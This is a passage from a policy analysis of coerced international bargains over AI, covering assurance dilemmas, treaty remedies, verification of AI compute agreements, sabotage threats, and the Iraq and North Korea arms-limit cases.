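With both embargoes in force, resisting is worth 8 to B, and the deal is worth 35. If conceding without relief would leave B with 2, conceding is worthwhile for B once the chance that A will keep its word exceeds about 18 per cent. But the concession might also destroy B's counter-leverage, for example by requiring B to dismantle the system it uses to restrict mineral exports. B could then no longer restrain A and might end up at −10 if A broke its word, so the chance of relief would have to exceed 40 per cent.

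Extra pressure can backfire, as an example with the same numbers shows. Suppose B puts the chance of relief at 20 per cent and is ready to concede. A then tightens its embargo, so that B loses another 4 a year until the embargo ends, whether or not B has conceded. Resisting is now worth 4 and conceding without relief −2, so the chance of relief that B needs in order to concede drops only from 18 to 16 per cent. If the tougher embargo also makes B suspect that A wants to ruin it, B's estimate of that chance might drop to 15 per cent, and B would refuse.

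Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested part of this theory in a survey experiment with 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administered. The researchers varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam. On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more believable and made China's restraint after an American concession about 0.2 points less believable. A record of keeping the Vietnam agreement made that restraint about 0.35 points more believable, had no clear effect on belief in the threat, and made participants about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

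Greater Chinese power still made participants less willing to resist overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The assurance dilemma therefore doesn't imply that weaker threats usually work better. Cebul and colleagues suggested that extra power might do more harm when the target already fully believes the threat. The participants were members of the public responding to an invented crisis, and government officials might weigh the risks differently.

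Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* gives several reasons a target might expect punishment even after complying. The coercer may be using talks as cover, as Japan did in 1941 when it kept negotiating with the United States after deciding on war. It may also have tied several demands to the same penalty. South Africa's apartheid government believed that giving up its nuclear programme would bring no relief, because the sanctions were also aimed at apartheid. Sometimes the coercer can't control its own side. In 1757 a French general accepted the surrender of a British garrison at Fort William Henry, but his Native allies, who had expected plunder as their only pay, attacked the retreating column. Finally, a concession can reveal something that provokes a new demand. A state that admitted to an undeclared data centre would face this risk.

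A coercer can reduce some of these fears by attaching a separate penalty to each demand, restraining allies who want more, and showing the target what it already knows. Pauly argues that targets need some assurance but not certainty, since every concession carries some risk. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* argues more narrowly that assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. If this is right, a state with modest demands can often succeed without giving assurances.

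Even a coercer that lifts the pressure may make new demands later. Under an 1876 trade agreement with the United States, the Kingdom of Hawaii's sugar industry came to depend on American buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, the United States used this dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. A country that builds its AI industry around imported chips could face similar pressure.

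### What the remedies can fix

One remedy is to split the deal into small steps, with each side moving only after the other has. Suppose B's first step puts a tenth of the gains at stake and the full deal follows a year later. By cheating on the first step, B would gain 1.5 once and lose 15 every year afterward, so it complies at any weight above 0.09. B can also test A by making only a sixth of its concession. If it gets no relief, it has lost 1 instead of 6 and can stop. However, the threshold returns to 0.5 once the full deal is in force, and a patient cheat will comply until then and cheat afterward.

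Small steps also prevent sudden shifts in power. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. The states never fight if each small concession shifts power only slightly, but they may fight if one more concession brings a sudden advantage, such as control of a mountain pass. Governments can tighten a cap on compute gradually, but they can't hand over a trained model piece by piece if only the complete copy is useful.

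Reversible concessions protect B if A breaks its promise. If B only suspends its mineral controls, it can reimpose them, so it needs only an 18 per cent chance of relief, rather than 40 per cent. But B can also reimpose them for bad reasons, which makes a suspension worth less to A than a permanent change, so A will probably offer less for it.

In escrow, a third party holds a payment until the other side has delivered. If the third party is independent, this stops either side from taking the benefit and giving nothing in return. In 2023 the United States arranged for $6 billion of Iranian money to be moved to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. Iran released five Americans, but after Hamas attacked Israel, Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money before Iran had used any of it. Escrow also suits money better than AI limits, because a third party cannot hold a year of forgone training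 and return it later.

An expiry date limits how long a party is bound by terms that no longer suit it, which helps when power is shifting. It should also speed up agreement, because in Fearon's model states have less reason to hold out for better terms if the deal will be short. But as the expiry date approaches, the parties have less future cooperation to lose by cheating. A realistic prospect of renewal reduces this problem. China's two-month extension of its suspended mineral ban has a somewhat similar effect, giving Washington a reason to behave well until the next decision but little reason to rely on Chinese supplies in the long run.

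Snapback is a clause that quickly restores lifted penalties when one side finds or alleges a breach. It makes cheating less attractive by lowering B's fallback. If it guarantees that the embargoes return, the threshold for compliance falls from 0.5 to 0.36. But it also weakens A's assurance, because A might use a false or trivial allegation to resume the pressure. Much therefore depends on who decides whether a breach has occurred. If A decides alone, snapback deters B from cheating largely by making B more afraid of A.

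A third-party guarantee could address both dangers if the guarantor can punish either side. Pauly cites Barbara Walter's argument that outside powers can help end civil wars by guaranteeing the security of both sides. No outside power could do this for the United States and China. A guarantor might be more useful in a deal between a great power and a small state, but the small state would still have to trust the guarantor to stand up to the great power.

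Ratification, or formal approval by a legislature, can make it harder for the next government to abandon a promise. It also brings in people who might otherwise block the deal later. This matters when the legislature controls sanctions relief, as in 2017, when Congress limited the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. Without ratification, the other side may doubt that the promise will outlast the person who made it. The trade lawyer Appleton reports in *Reciprocal in Name Only* that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told senators the administration wouldn't seek congressional approval for its new trade deals unless they changed existing law. Tariffs led other governments to seek such deals, and *The America First Trade Policy in Practice* (2025) describes court challenges to those tariffs. A ruling against the tariffs could remove the pressure behind the deals. Seeking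 ratification is risky, though, because the legislature may reject the deal or demand more.

### Are coerced promises worthless?

In the formulas, B's reason to keep a promise made under pressure weakens as its fallback improves. This partly supports the common objection that such a promise will last only until the weaker side can escape it. But escape may take many years, and B may come to value the deal for other reasons. Libya gave up its nuclear programme under pressure in 2003. Pauly concludes that the United States and Britain, rather than Libya, went back on the bargain when they helped topple Muammar Qaddafi eight years later.

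Another objection is that such promises have no legal force. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has two articles on coercion, which the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO) reproduces. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the state's representative, for example by threatening a negotiator. Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was obtained by threatening or using force against the state itself, in violation of the principles of international law in the UN Charter.

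Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties doesn't mention embargoes or tariffs. The United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties, which adopted the convention, condemned economic and political pressure separately in its non-binding *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*. Del Negro's *The validity of treaties concluded under coercion of the state* (2017) calls the status of treaties obtained by non-military coercion one of the biggest unresolved problems in treaty law. Recent American tariff deals have made the question more pressing. Opinio Juris' *Unequal Treaties Revisited* (2026) argues that an agreement's validity may be open to question even when the coercion fell short of armed force. A state that accepted AI limits to end a chip embargo could make this argument, but its case would be weak under the wording of Article 52.

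Opinio Juris' *Bombs for Bargains* (2026) asks whether a treaty that Iran signed under bombardment and naval blockade would be void. Lawyers have had a similar debate about a peace treaty between Russia and Ukraine. According to Völkerrechtsblog, some scholars think Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (VCLT) could prevent such a treaty while Russian troops remain in Ukraine. *Could VCLT 52 Block a Peace Treaty Entailing Territory Transfer* (2026) rejects the idea that the article absolutely prohibits territorial settlements after a war. A state can also benefit from force used by another. Just Security asked whether the minerals agreement between the United States and Ukraine would be tainted if Washington had exploited the pressure created by Russia's invasion.

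Even a clear legal answer would settle only whether the promise is legally binding. A government can still break a valid treaty if it is willing to accept the consequences, or keep observing a void one because stopping would be worse.

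## Inspection rights compared with other forms of leverage

In the worked example so far, state A always found out eventually when state B broke their deal, but real governments may never find out. B could train a forbidden model in a data centre that A has never heard of. A could also accuse B of a breach that never happened. An agreed right to inspect helps with both problems, because it lets A turn a suspicion into evidence that can trigger a penalty, and lets an honest B prove that it has complied. It also makes snapback less frightening for B, since A will find it harder to restore penalties on a pretext if inspectors have just found nothing wrong.

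An inspection does not itself impose a penalty. American agencies are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and its agents carried out on-site checks with Singaporean law enforcement. The consequences had to come from Nvidia, which stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and from the Justice Department, which took over the criminal case. That case was still open in November 2026. No court or prosecutor has this kind of authority over two rival states, so an inspection right between them is only as strong as the penalty the inspecting state is prepared to impose.

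### How likely detection must be

Suppose B is deciding whether to cheat once. Let *G* be what it gains if nobody notices, *L* what it loses if A catches it, and *p* the chance that A catches it. Cheating doesn't pay if (1 − *p*)*G* is no more than *pL*, which simplifies to

*p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*)

In the earlier example, B gets 35 a year by complying and 50 by cheating, so *G* is 15. If both states impose their embargoes after a breach, B's payoff falls from 35 to 8, so *L* is 27 and A needs a detection chance of about 0.36. If A only ends the deal, B's payoff falls to 20, so *L* is 15 and A needs a detection chance of 0.5.

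A can reach these levels with several weak inspections. If three independent inspections each have a 0.2 chance of exposing the breach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. This is enough to deter B if embargoes will follow, but not if A will only end the deal. A fourth such inspection would raise the chance to 0.59 and deter B in both cases. The calculation fails if the inspections share a weakness. For example, if all three teams rely on the same false inventory, the second and third add nothing.

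False alarms make deterrence harder, because honesty no longer protects B completely. If an honest B has a chance *f* of suffering the penalty anyway, the required detection chance rises to (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*). With embargoes and an *f* of 0.1, it rises from 0.36 to 0.42. Cankaya, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns in the June 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a failed technical check could mean cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of data. The agreement will soon collapse if A treats every anomaly as a breach, but B can pass off cheating as a malfunction if A dismisses them all. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends in a finding of either error or intent.

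The formula also assumes that B loses its gain when A catches it. If B has already finished the forbidden model and can keep it, A needs *pL* to be at least *G*. This requires a detection chance of 0.56 with embargoes, and without them A would have to be certain of catching B. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the same problem. Inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the finished model can report the run but can't give advance warning of it.

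Governments seldom choose the number of inspections by calculation. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. If each inspection had a 0.2 chance of exposing a violation, three inspections would have a 0.49 chance and seven a 0.79 chance, but each side's proposed number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

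### Why states refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that arms control deals fail because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating also see things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. Fear of secret cheating is not a sufficient explanation, it argues, because a state can always let its rival inspect it. In its model, if openness had no drawback, two states could make a deal however tempting cheating was, even with imperfect monitoring. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

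In the worked example, inspections can leave B worse off even if it complies. Suppose they teach A enough about B's data centres to raise A's fallback by 10, to 60, and lower B's by 5, to 15. If A insists on new terms, an equal split of the surplus gives A 72.5 and B 27.5, instead of 65 and 35, so B loses 7.5 a year. B is also more tempted to cheat. It would gain 22.5 by cheating and lose only 12.5 if A ended the deal, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If the inspections instead raised A's fallback to 90, the two fallbacks would add up to more than the deal is worth, and A would abandon it.

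This trade-off between transparency and security is worst when inspectors have to look in many places and those places hold other secrets. Inspectors have to look in more places when the forbidden activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work. Coe and Vaynman compare two nuclear bans. A ban on producing fissile material, the fuel for a bomb, needs inspectors at a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning the material into weapons would need them at many military bases, where a government could disguise the work as tests of conventional explosives.

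A state may oppose inspections to hide its weakness. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections under a general disarmament agreement because they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had dwindled. British ministers feared that France would then stop trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in negotiations between the world wars, during the Cold War and over Iraq's weapons before 2003. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The records they cite leave little doubt that governments worried about espionage, but it is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome, because officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons can also cite espionage. Earlier scholars put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents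 are powerful mainly because the trade-off rules out the monitoring that would satisfy them.

### What AI inspectors might see

Data centres are difficult to inspect because the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Daley notes that to check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how the chips connect, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its compute and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

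Model weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training a model, are more sensitive still. Anyone who copies them has the model, and no later agreement can undo that. Inspectors who want to test a model therefore need a way to run it without being able to copy it. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code that would do the checking. Unlike a human inspector, code can be made to retain only the agreed result. A small program is easier to examine than all the chips and software it runs on.

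Chip factories pose a milder problem if inspectors only count the chips produced. A rival would still learn from the count how much the factory can produce, and could also use a register of where the chips went to choose targets for sabotage.

Daley worries that better technology could make agreement harder. Software that detects a forbidden training run from power readings can also be used to infer a laboratory's schedule from them, perhaps years later and with better models. A state that expects this will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access, and that demand increases the fear of espionage again. This argument rests on history rather than a measured effect, but it implies that designers should test what a monitoring system leaks as carefully as what it detects. Daley argues that these systems need filterability, meaning that the inspected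 side must be able to separate the proof of compliance from everything else and verify what the other side collected and kept.

Coe and Vaynman suggest some ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, provided that it kept out both sides' spies. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. Satellites can reduce the need to enter sites. Sensors can also be limited to checking one thing. Under the 1987 missile treaty, a device at a Soviet factory could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

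### Which methods are ready

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that declared AI work is what its owner claims and find any work the owner has not declared. The paper proposes six layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. Each could eventually provide evidence of compliance on its own, so anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. This conclusion rests on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and it covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

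*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, was similarly hopeful that states could become able to verify rules on data centres within a few years. Two later studies rated individual methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covered methods that the US government and chip exporters could introduce within about a year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) graded 20 technical mechanisms from deployable to speculative. The following table combines these assessments with those of Baker and colleagues.

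| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | How many chips a company bought and where they should be | Resold chips and those with no known owner | Sales records exist. Remote location checks are possible within about a year. |
| Site visits | Which chips are at a declared site | Other sites, and equipment staged for the visit | Ready, if the host grants access |
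| Power monitoring | Whether a large group of chips is working hard | What the chips are computing | Ready for rough estimates |
| Network taps and workload checks | Whether the declared job is the one that ran | Work on chips outside the monitored network | Early pilots |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | Older chips without the meter | Years away |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and the purpose of known ones | Anything that loyal or frightened staff conceal | Ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |

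New chips are the easiest to account for, because few companies make the processors and only three make the fast memory they need. Chips already in use are harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by the research institute Epoch AI. (A GPU is the type of chip most AI developers use.) Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent. Its search covered only large facilities, so a government with spies and subpoenas could do better. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

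Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if AI came to need less compute, finding hidden chips would be the first part of an agreement to fail, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory onward, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address whether governments and companies would accept such tracking.

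Site visits need no new technology, but inspectors do need a reliable list of what should be in the building so they can check serial numbers against it. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but too labour-intensive for routine use. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme in which dummy servers stood in for equipment already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check who is showing them around and whether the machines work.

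Inspectors could use a remote location check to decide which sites to visit. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. The method would be cheap and would reveal little beyond the chip's location, but it cannot track a chip sitting in a warehouse or on a ship. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a bill requiring location tracking for exported chips passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2026, and that a Senate version went into the annual defence bill.

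It is harder to tell what chips are doing. Large training runs draw a lot of power for a long time, but so do climate simulations, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Software that also measures network traffic and memory use has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in that test were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

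Workload checks go further by re-running part of the work. In Cankaya's design, a device taps the data centre's network and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hash, while the operator keeps the data. The inspectors later choose some jobs at random. The operator loads the data for those jobs into a sealed set of computers, which check that the data match the hash, repeat the computation and release only the agreed result. If one job in a hundred were illicit and inspectors checked 300, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Cankaya wants a system that operators can add to existing data centres within months for less than a tenth of the hardware's cost. The system would still need guards and cameras to prevent tampering.

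The first pilots are under way. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system of this kind on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring of H100 servers and publishes its failures as well as its successes. These are the developers' own descriptions of work in progress, and one rack is a much easier test than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips owned by a hostile government. The researchers also come from few countries. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley and describes a treaty-oriented verification community in mainland China as essentially nonexistent. The Chinese government is unlikely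 to trust equipment that its own engineers did not help design.

Meters inside the chips would be more precise, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Ansari's main finding is that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes could fill some of the gap. Baker and colleagues consider both relatively simple to introduce, and governments have used them before. They matter particularly for rules on research. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, AI research needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace, so a colleague may be the only person able to report it. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how safe they feel reporting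 it. An employee takes a much greater risk in reporting a secret project ordered by their own government than one ordered by their company.

An agreement about where particular chips are located could start soon, using inspectors and serial numbers, but one about what the chips compute would still depend on equipment that nobody has shown to work against a state determined to defeat it.

### Denial, market access and publicity

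A government can deny inputs without the other side's permission, which is the main advantage of denial over inspection. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips, for example, took effect the day it was announced. But a government that relies on denial alone learns little about what the target is doing, and denial encourages the target to look for substitutes, as described earlier. According to The Korea Times, the November rule requires foreign data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users, which partly makes up for the lack of information.

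Inspection can also make denial more precise. A government that can't tell a hospital's computing from an army's has to ban sales to both. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the exporting government could verify how a buyer uses its chips, it could replace some bans on whole countries with conditions on use, and chip companies would keep more of their revenue. The buyer could also earn relief from the restrictions, which a countrywide ban does not allow.

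A government that controls access to a market can regularly demand information, since companies must file documents to sell there. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Control over market access also gives a government no leverage over a military programme that sells nothing.

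Publicity takes the fewest resources of these tools and is one of the fastest. A government that publishes evidence of a breach can embarrass the other side and win support for penalties. But it can't withdraw the accusation afterwards, and it may expose the source of the evidence, making the next breach harder to find. Proof that one state is cheating can also weaken other states' reasons to comply, a risk that the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson identified and that Coe and Vaynman mention. Publicity works best against governments and companies that depend on public approval.

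### Threats of sabotage

The most coercive of the well-known AI proposals is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state about to build AI far more capable than humans would threaten its rivals' survival, and that the rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The rivals' possible responses range from spying and covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this position and should make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and clarifying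 how each side would escalate.

At its best, the proposal could restrain a rival without a treaty or trust. A state that fears a sudden loss of power could turn to sabotage, which is less destructive than the preventive war Powell described. The threat of sabotage may also be believable, because a state that expects to be at its rival's mercy would want to act anyway. Large data centres are hard to hide, and they depend on power and cooling that an attacker could disrupt. The leading state would then have a strong reason to admit inspectors, who could show that it was not attempting a decisive breakthrough.

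The proposal depends on information that inspectors also struggle to get. A rival can see a large data centre from above but cannot tell how close the model inside is to a dangerous ability, and a breakthrough might come from a better algorithm rather than a larger data centre. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under this proposal, it would have to attack first, based on a guess about what another country's engineers were about to achieve.

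Sabotage may only delay a project. A developer that has kept a copy of its weights can resume on other chips, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly. The target would also have good reason to disperse and hide its chips, which would make both later sabotage and later inspections harder. The methods most likely to stop a project, such as missile strikes, are also the most likely to start a war with a nuclear-armed state, so the target may doubt that anyone would use them. Covert cyberattacks are safer for the attacker but make a poor warning, because the target may be unable to tell an attack from an accident.

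The threat of sabotage also has an assurance problem, because no government has defined how much AI progress would provoke an attack. Without a definition, a company training an ordinary commercial model could look like a target. Defining the limit and checking who respects it would take much of the negotiation and inspection that the threat was supposed to replace. The threat is therefore a poor substitute for inspectors, though it may give a leading state a good reason to accept them.

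### The five forms compared

The ratings below are judgements about a dispute between two powerful states, each able to retaliate. The risk of escalation would usually be lower against a small state or a company.

| Form of leverage | Speed | Reversibility | Cost to the user | Information gained | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Slow to negotiate, then days to months per inspection | Visits can stop, but inspectors keep what they learned | Staff and equipment, and usually opening one's own sites in return | High at declared sites, low elsewhere | Low, unless the host refuses entry or suspects spying |
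| Denial of inputs | A rule can start at once, but its effect on AI may take months or years | High in law, lower in practice once the target has found substitutes | Lost sales and possible retaliation | Low, unless sellers must report their users | Moderate |
| Market access | Months or years for new laws, days for some tariffs | Fairly high | Higher prices or fewer products at home | Moderate, but mostly self-reported | Low to moderate |
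| Publicity | Hours or days | Very low | Small, unless it exposes a source | Low, though it may encourage whistleblowers | Low to moderate |
| Sabotage or force | Fast to carry out after long preparation | Threats can end, but damage and deaths remain | Possibly war | Low, and an attack may close off existing sources | High |

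## Arms limits accepted under sanctions: Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran

Since 1991, the United States and its partners have used sanctions and threats to obtain limits on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons from four weaker states. They promised each state some relief in return, and inspectors checked at least part of each bargain. Only Libya did nearly everything it had promised. Eight years after the deal, its government fell to a rebellion that Western powers supported with air strikes.

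### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq accepted arms limits as a condition of a ceasefire. A US-led coalition had just driven its army out of Kuwait, and a UN trade embargo imposed in August 1990 was still in force. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to give up all chemical and biological weapons, ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material for nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held and where. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear programmes worldwide, would deal with the nuclear sites.

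The resolution set two standards for sanctions relief. Under paragraph 22, other countries could buy Iraqi goods again, above all oil, once the Council had approved a compensation fund and agreed that Iraq had completed the weapons steps. Under paragraph 21, every 60 days the Council would review the ban on selling most goods to Iraq, considering the government's "policies and practices" in general. Iraq could therefore expect to regain its oil income through disarmament alone, but only if the Council agreed that it had disarmed, and the United States could veto that decision.

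Iraq cheated from the start. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), it declared 48 operational missiles and kept 85, and it declared none of its biological weapons. In March 1992 Iraq admitted keeping some banned weapons but claimed to have secretly destroyed them the previous summer. If this was true, Iraq had also destroyed most of the proof that it had given them up.

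The inspectors still achieved a great deal. By March 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 operational missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and the whole of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant (UNSCOM, 1998). It had also uncovered the biological programme and Iraq's work on the nerve agent VX, though much of the evidence on biological weapons emerged after Hussein Kamel, an official who had directed many of the deceptions, defected in 1995.

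Meanwhile, American officials said repeatedly that disarmament would not be enough to end the sanctions. Less than seven weeks after the resolution, MEES's *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991) reported that the American and British governments wanted to keep the sanctions until Saddam Hussein lost power. In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright (1997) rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq also had to prove its peaceful intentions by obeying every relevant resolution, and that the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam's intentions would never be peaceful. The next day, Iraq's Permanent Representative to the UN protested that this contradicted paragraph 22, and the paragraph's wording gave him a good case.

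Albright argued that Iraq would have recovered its oil trade if it had complied early. This is possible, but Washington and London had taken their position before inspectors knew the extent of the cheating. Later statements were more ambiguous. The Institute for Public Accuracy, an American advocacy group, quotes President Bill Clinton saying in November 1997 that Saddam had ensured sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". Clinton was responding to Iraqi obstruction and may have meant this as a warning rather than a fixed policy, but Iraq's leaders had little reason to hear it that way.

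The British Iraq Inquiry found that by 1997 most inspections went ahead without hindrance. Visiting teams had carried out more than 170 site inspections since April, and resident teams more than 700. But Iraq kept inspectors out of three sites in a single week that autumn, and in August 1998 it stopped cooperating with new inspections. The Security Council responded by suspending its regular reviews of the sanctions, a decision that Clinton (1998), in *Statement on the United Nations Security Council Vote on Iraq*, praised as decisive. It was a weak penalty because, by Albright's count, the Council had already reviewed the sanctions 36 times without lifting them.

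On 31 October 1998 Iraq ended the remaining monitoring too. The same day, Clinton signed a law making it American policy to support Saddam's removal. Iraq gave way in November under the threat of air strikes, but UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported in December that it was still obstructing his teams. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Butler's report to the Council the following month, *Disarmament*, devoted an annex to Iraq's obstruction. No UN weapons inspector worked in Iraq again under the Council's disarmament mandate for almost four years.

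The threat of invasion brought inspectors back to Iraq. In November 2002, with American forces gathering in the region, the Security Council offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, and inspections resumed within weeks. The inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the range limit. Iraq also tried to recover missing proof that it had destroyed weapons earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* describes excavations at a site where Iraq said it had destroyed 157 bombs built for biological agents. Together with an earlier dig, they accounted for 128 of the bombs. The inspectors asked for several more months, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

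After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a search team led by the United States, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no evidence that Iraq had kept biological weapons after the early 1990s, although work that could have supported a new programme continued until inspectors destroyed Al-Hakam in 1996. It also concluded that Saddam had wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, and to keep Iran unsure of what he had.

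In 1997, Albright cited UNSCOM chairman Rolf Ekeus's view that Iraq very probably still had an operational missile force. The Survey Group's evidence suggests he was wrong, though Iraq's lies had made the mistake reasonable. A state that expects to be penalized whatever it does has little reason to be honest. Iraq was close to that position by the late 1990s, partly through its own doing.

### North Korea, 1994 to 2002

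The Agreed Framework with North Korea relied on small, matched steps. In 1985, North Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans it from building nuclear weapons. *The History of the 1994 Agreed Framework* (History News Network, 2006) recounts that North Korea missed the 18-month deadline for agreeing to inspections. When inspectors came in 1992, their samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium, one of the two main bomb materials, than it admitted. In 1994, it removed fuel from its reactor that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States prepared to seek UN sanctions and considered air strikes, while North Korea warned that it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

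Under the *Agreed Framework*, signed in October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. The facilities involved were a working 5-megawatt reactor, a partly built plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and two larger reactors under construction, according to KEDO, the consortium set up to supply the promised energy. In return, North Korea would receive two light-water reactors, which are less suitable for making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. It would also receive fuel oil until the first reactor was running. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the oil would amount to 150,000 tons by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that.

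The IAEA monitored the freeze from the beginning, but North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until KEDO had completed a significant part of the reactor project. Dismantling was to come later still. This order protected North Korea from giving up everything and receiving nothing, but Washington had to accept not knowing whether North Korea already had enough plutonium for a bomb or two.

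The freeze held for eight years. North Korea stopped the small reactor, sealed its used fuel under IAEA supervision and abandoned work on the larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. The other parts of the agreement worked less well. Oil often arrived late. The United States eased its trade restrictions only slightly in 1995 and did not make larger cuts until 2000. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* says the first new reactor was unlikely to operate before 2008, five years behind schedule.

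Some of the delay was North Korea's fault. After one of its submarines landed commandos in South Korea in 1996, for example, Seoul held up the reactor project. But the American promise also had a weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes the accord as an executive agreement that the Clinton administration could carry out only with help from Congress. Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of both houses less than three weeks after the signing.

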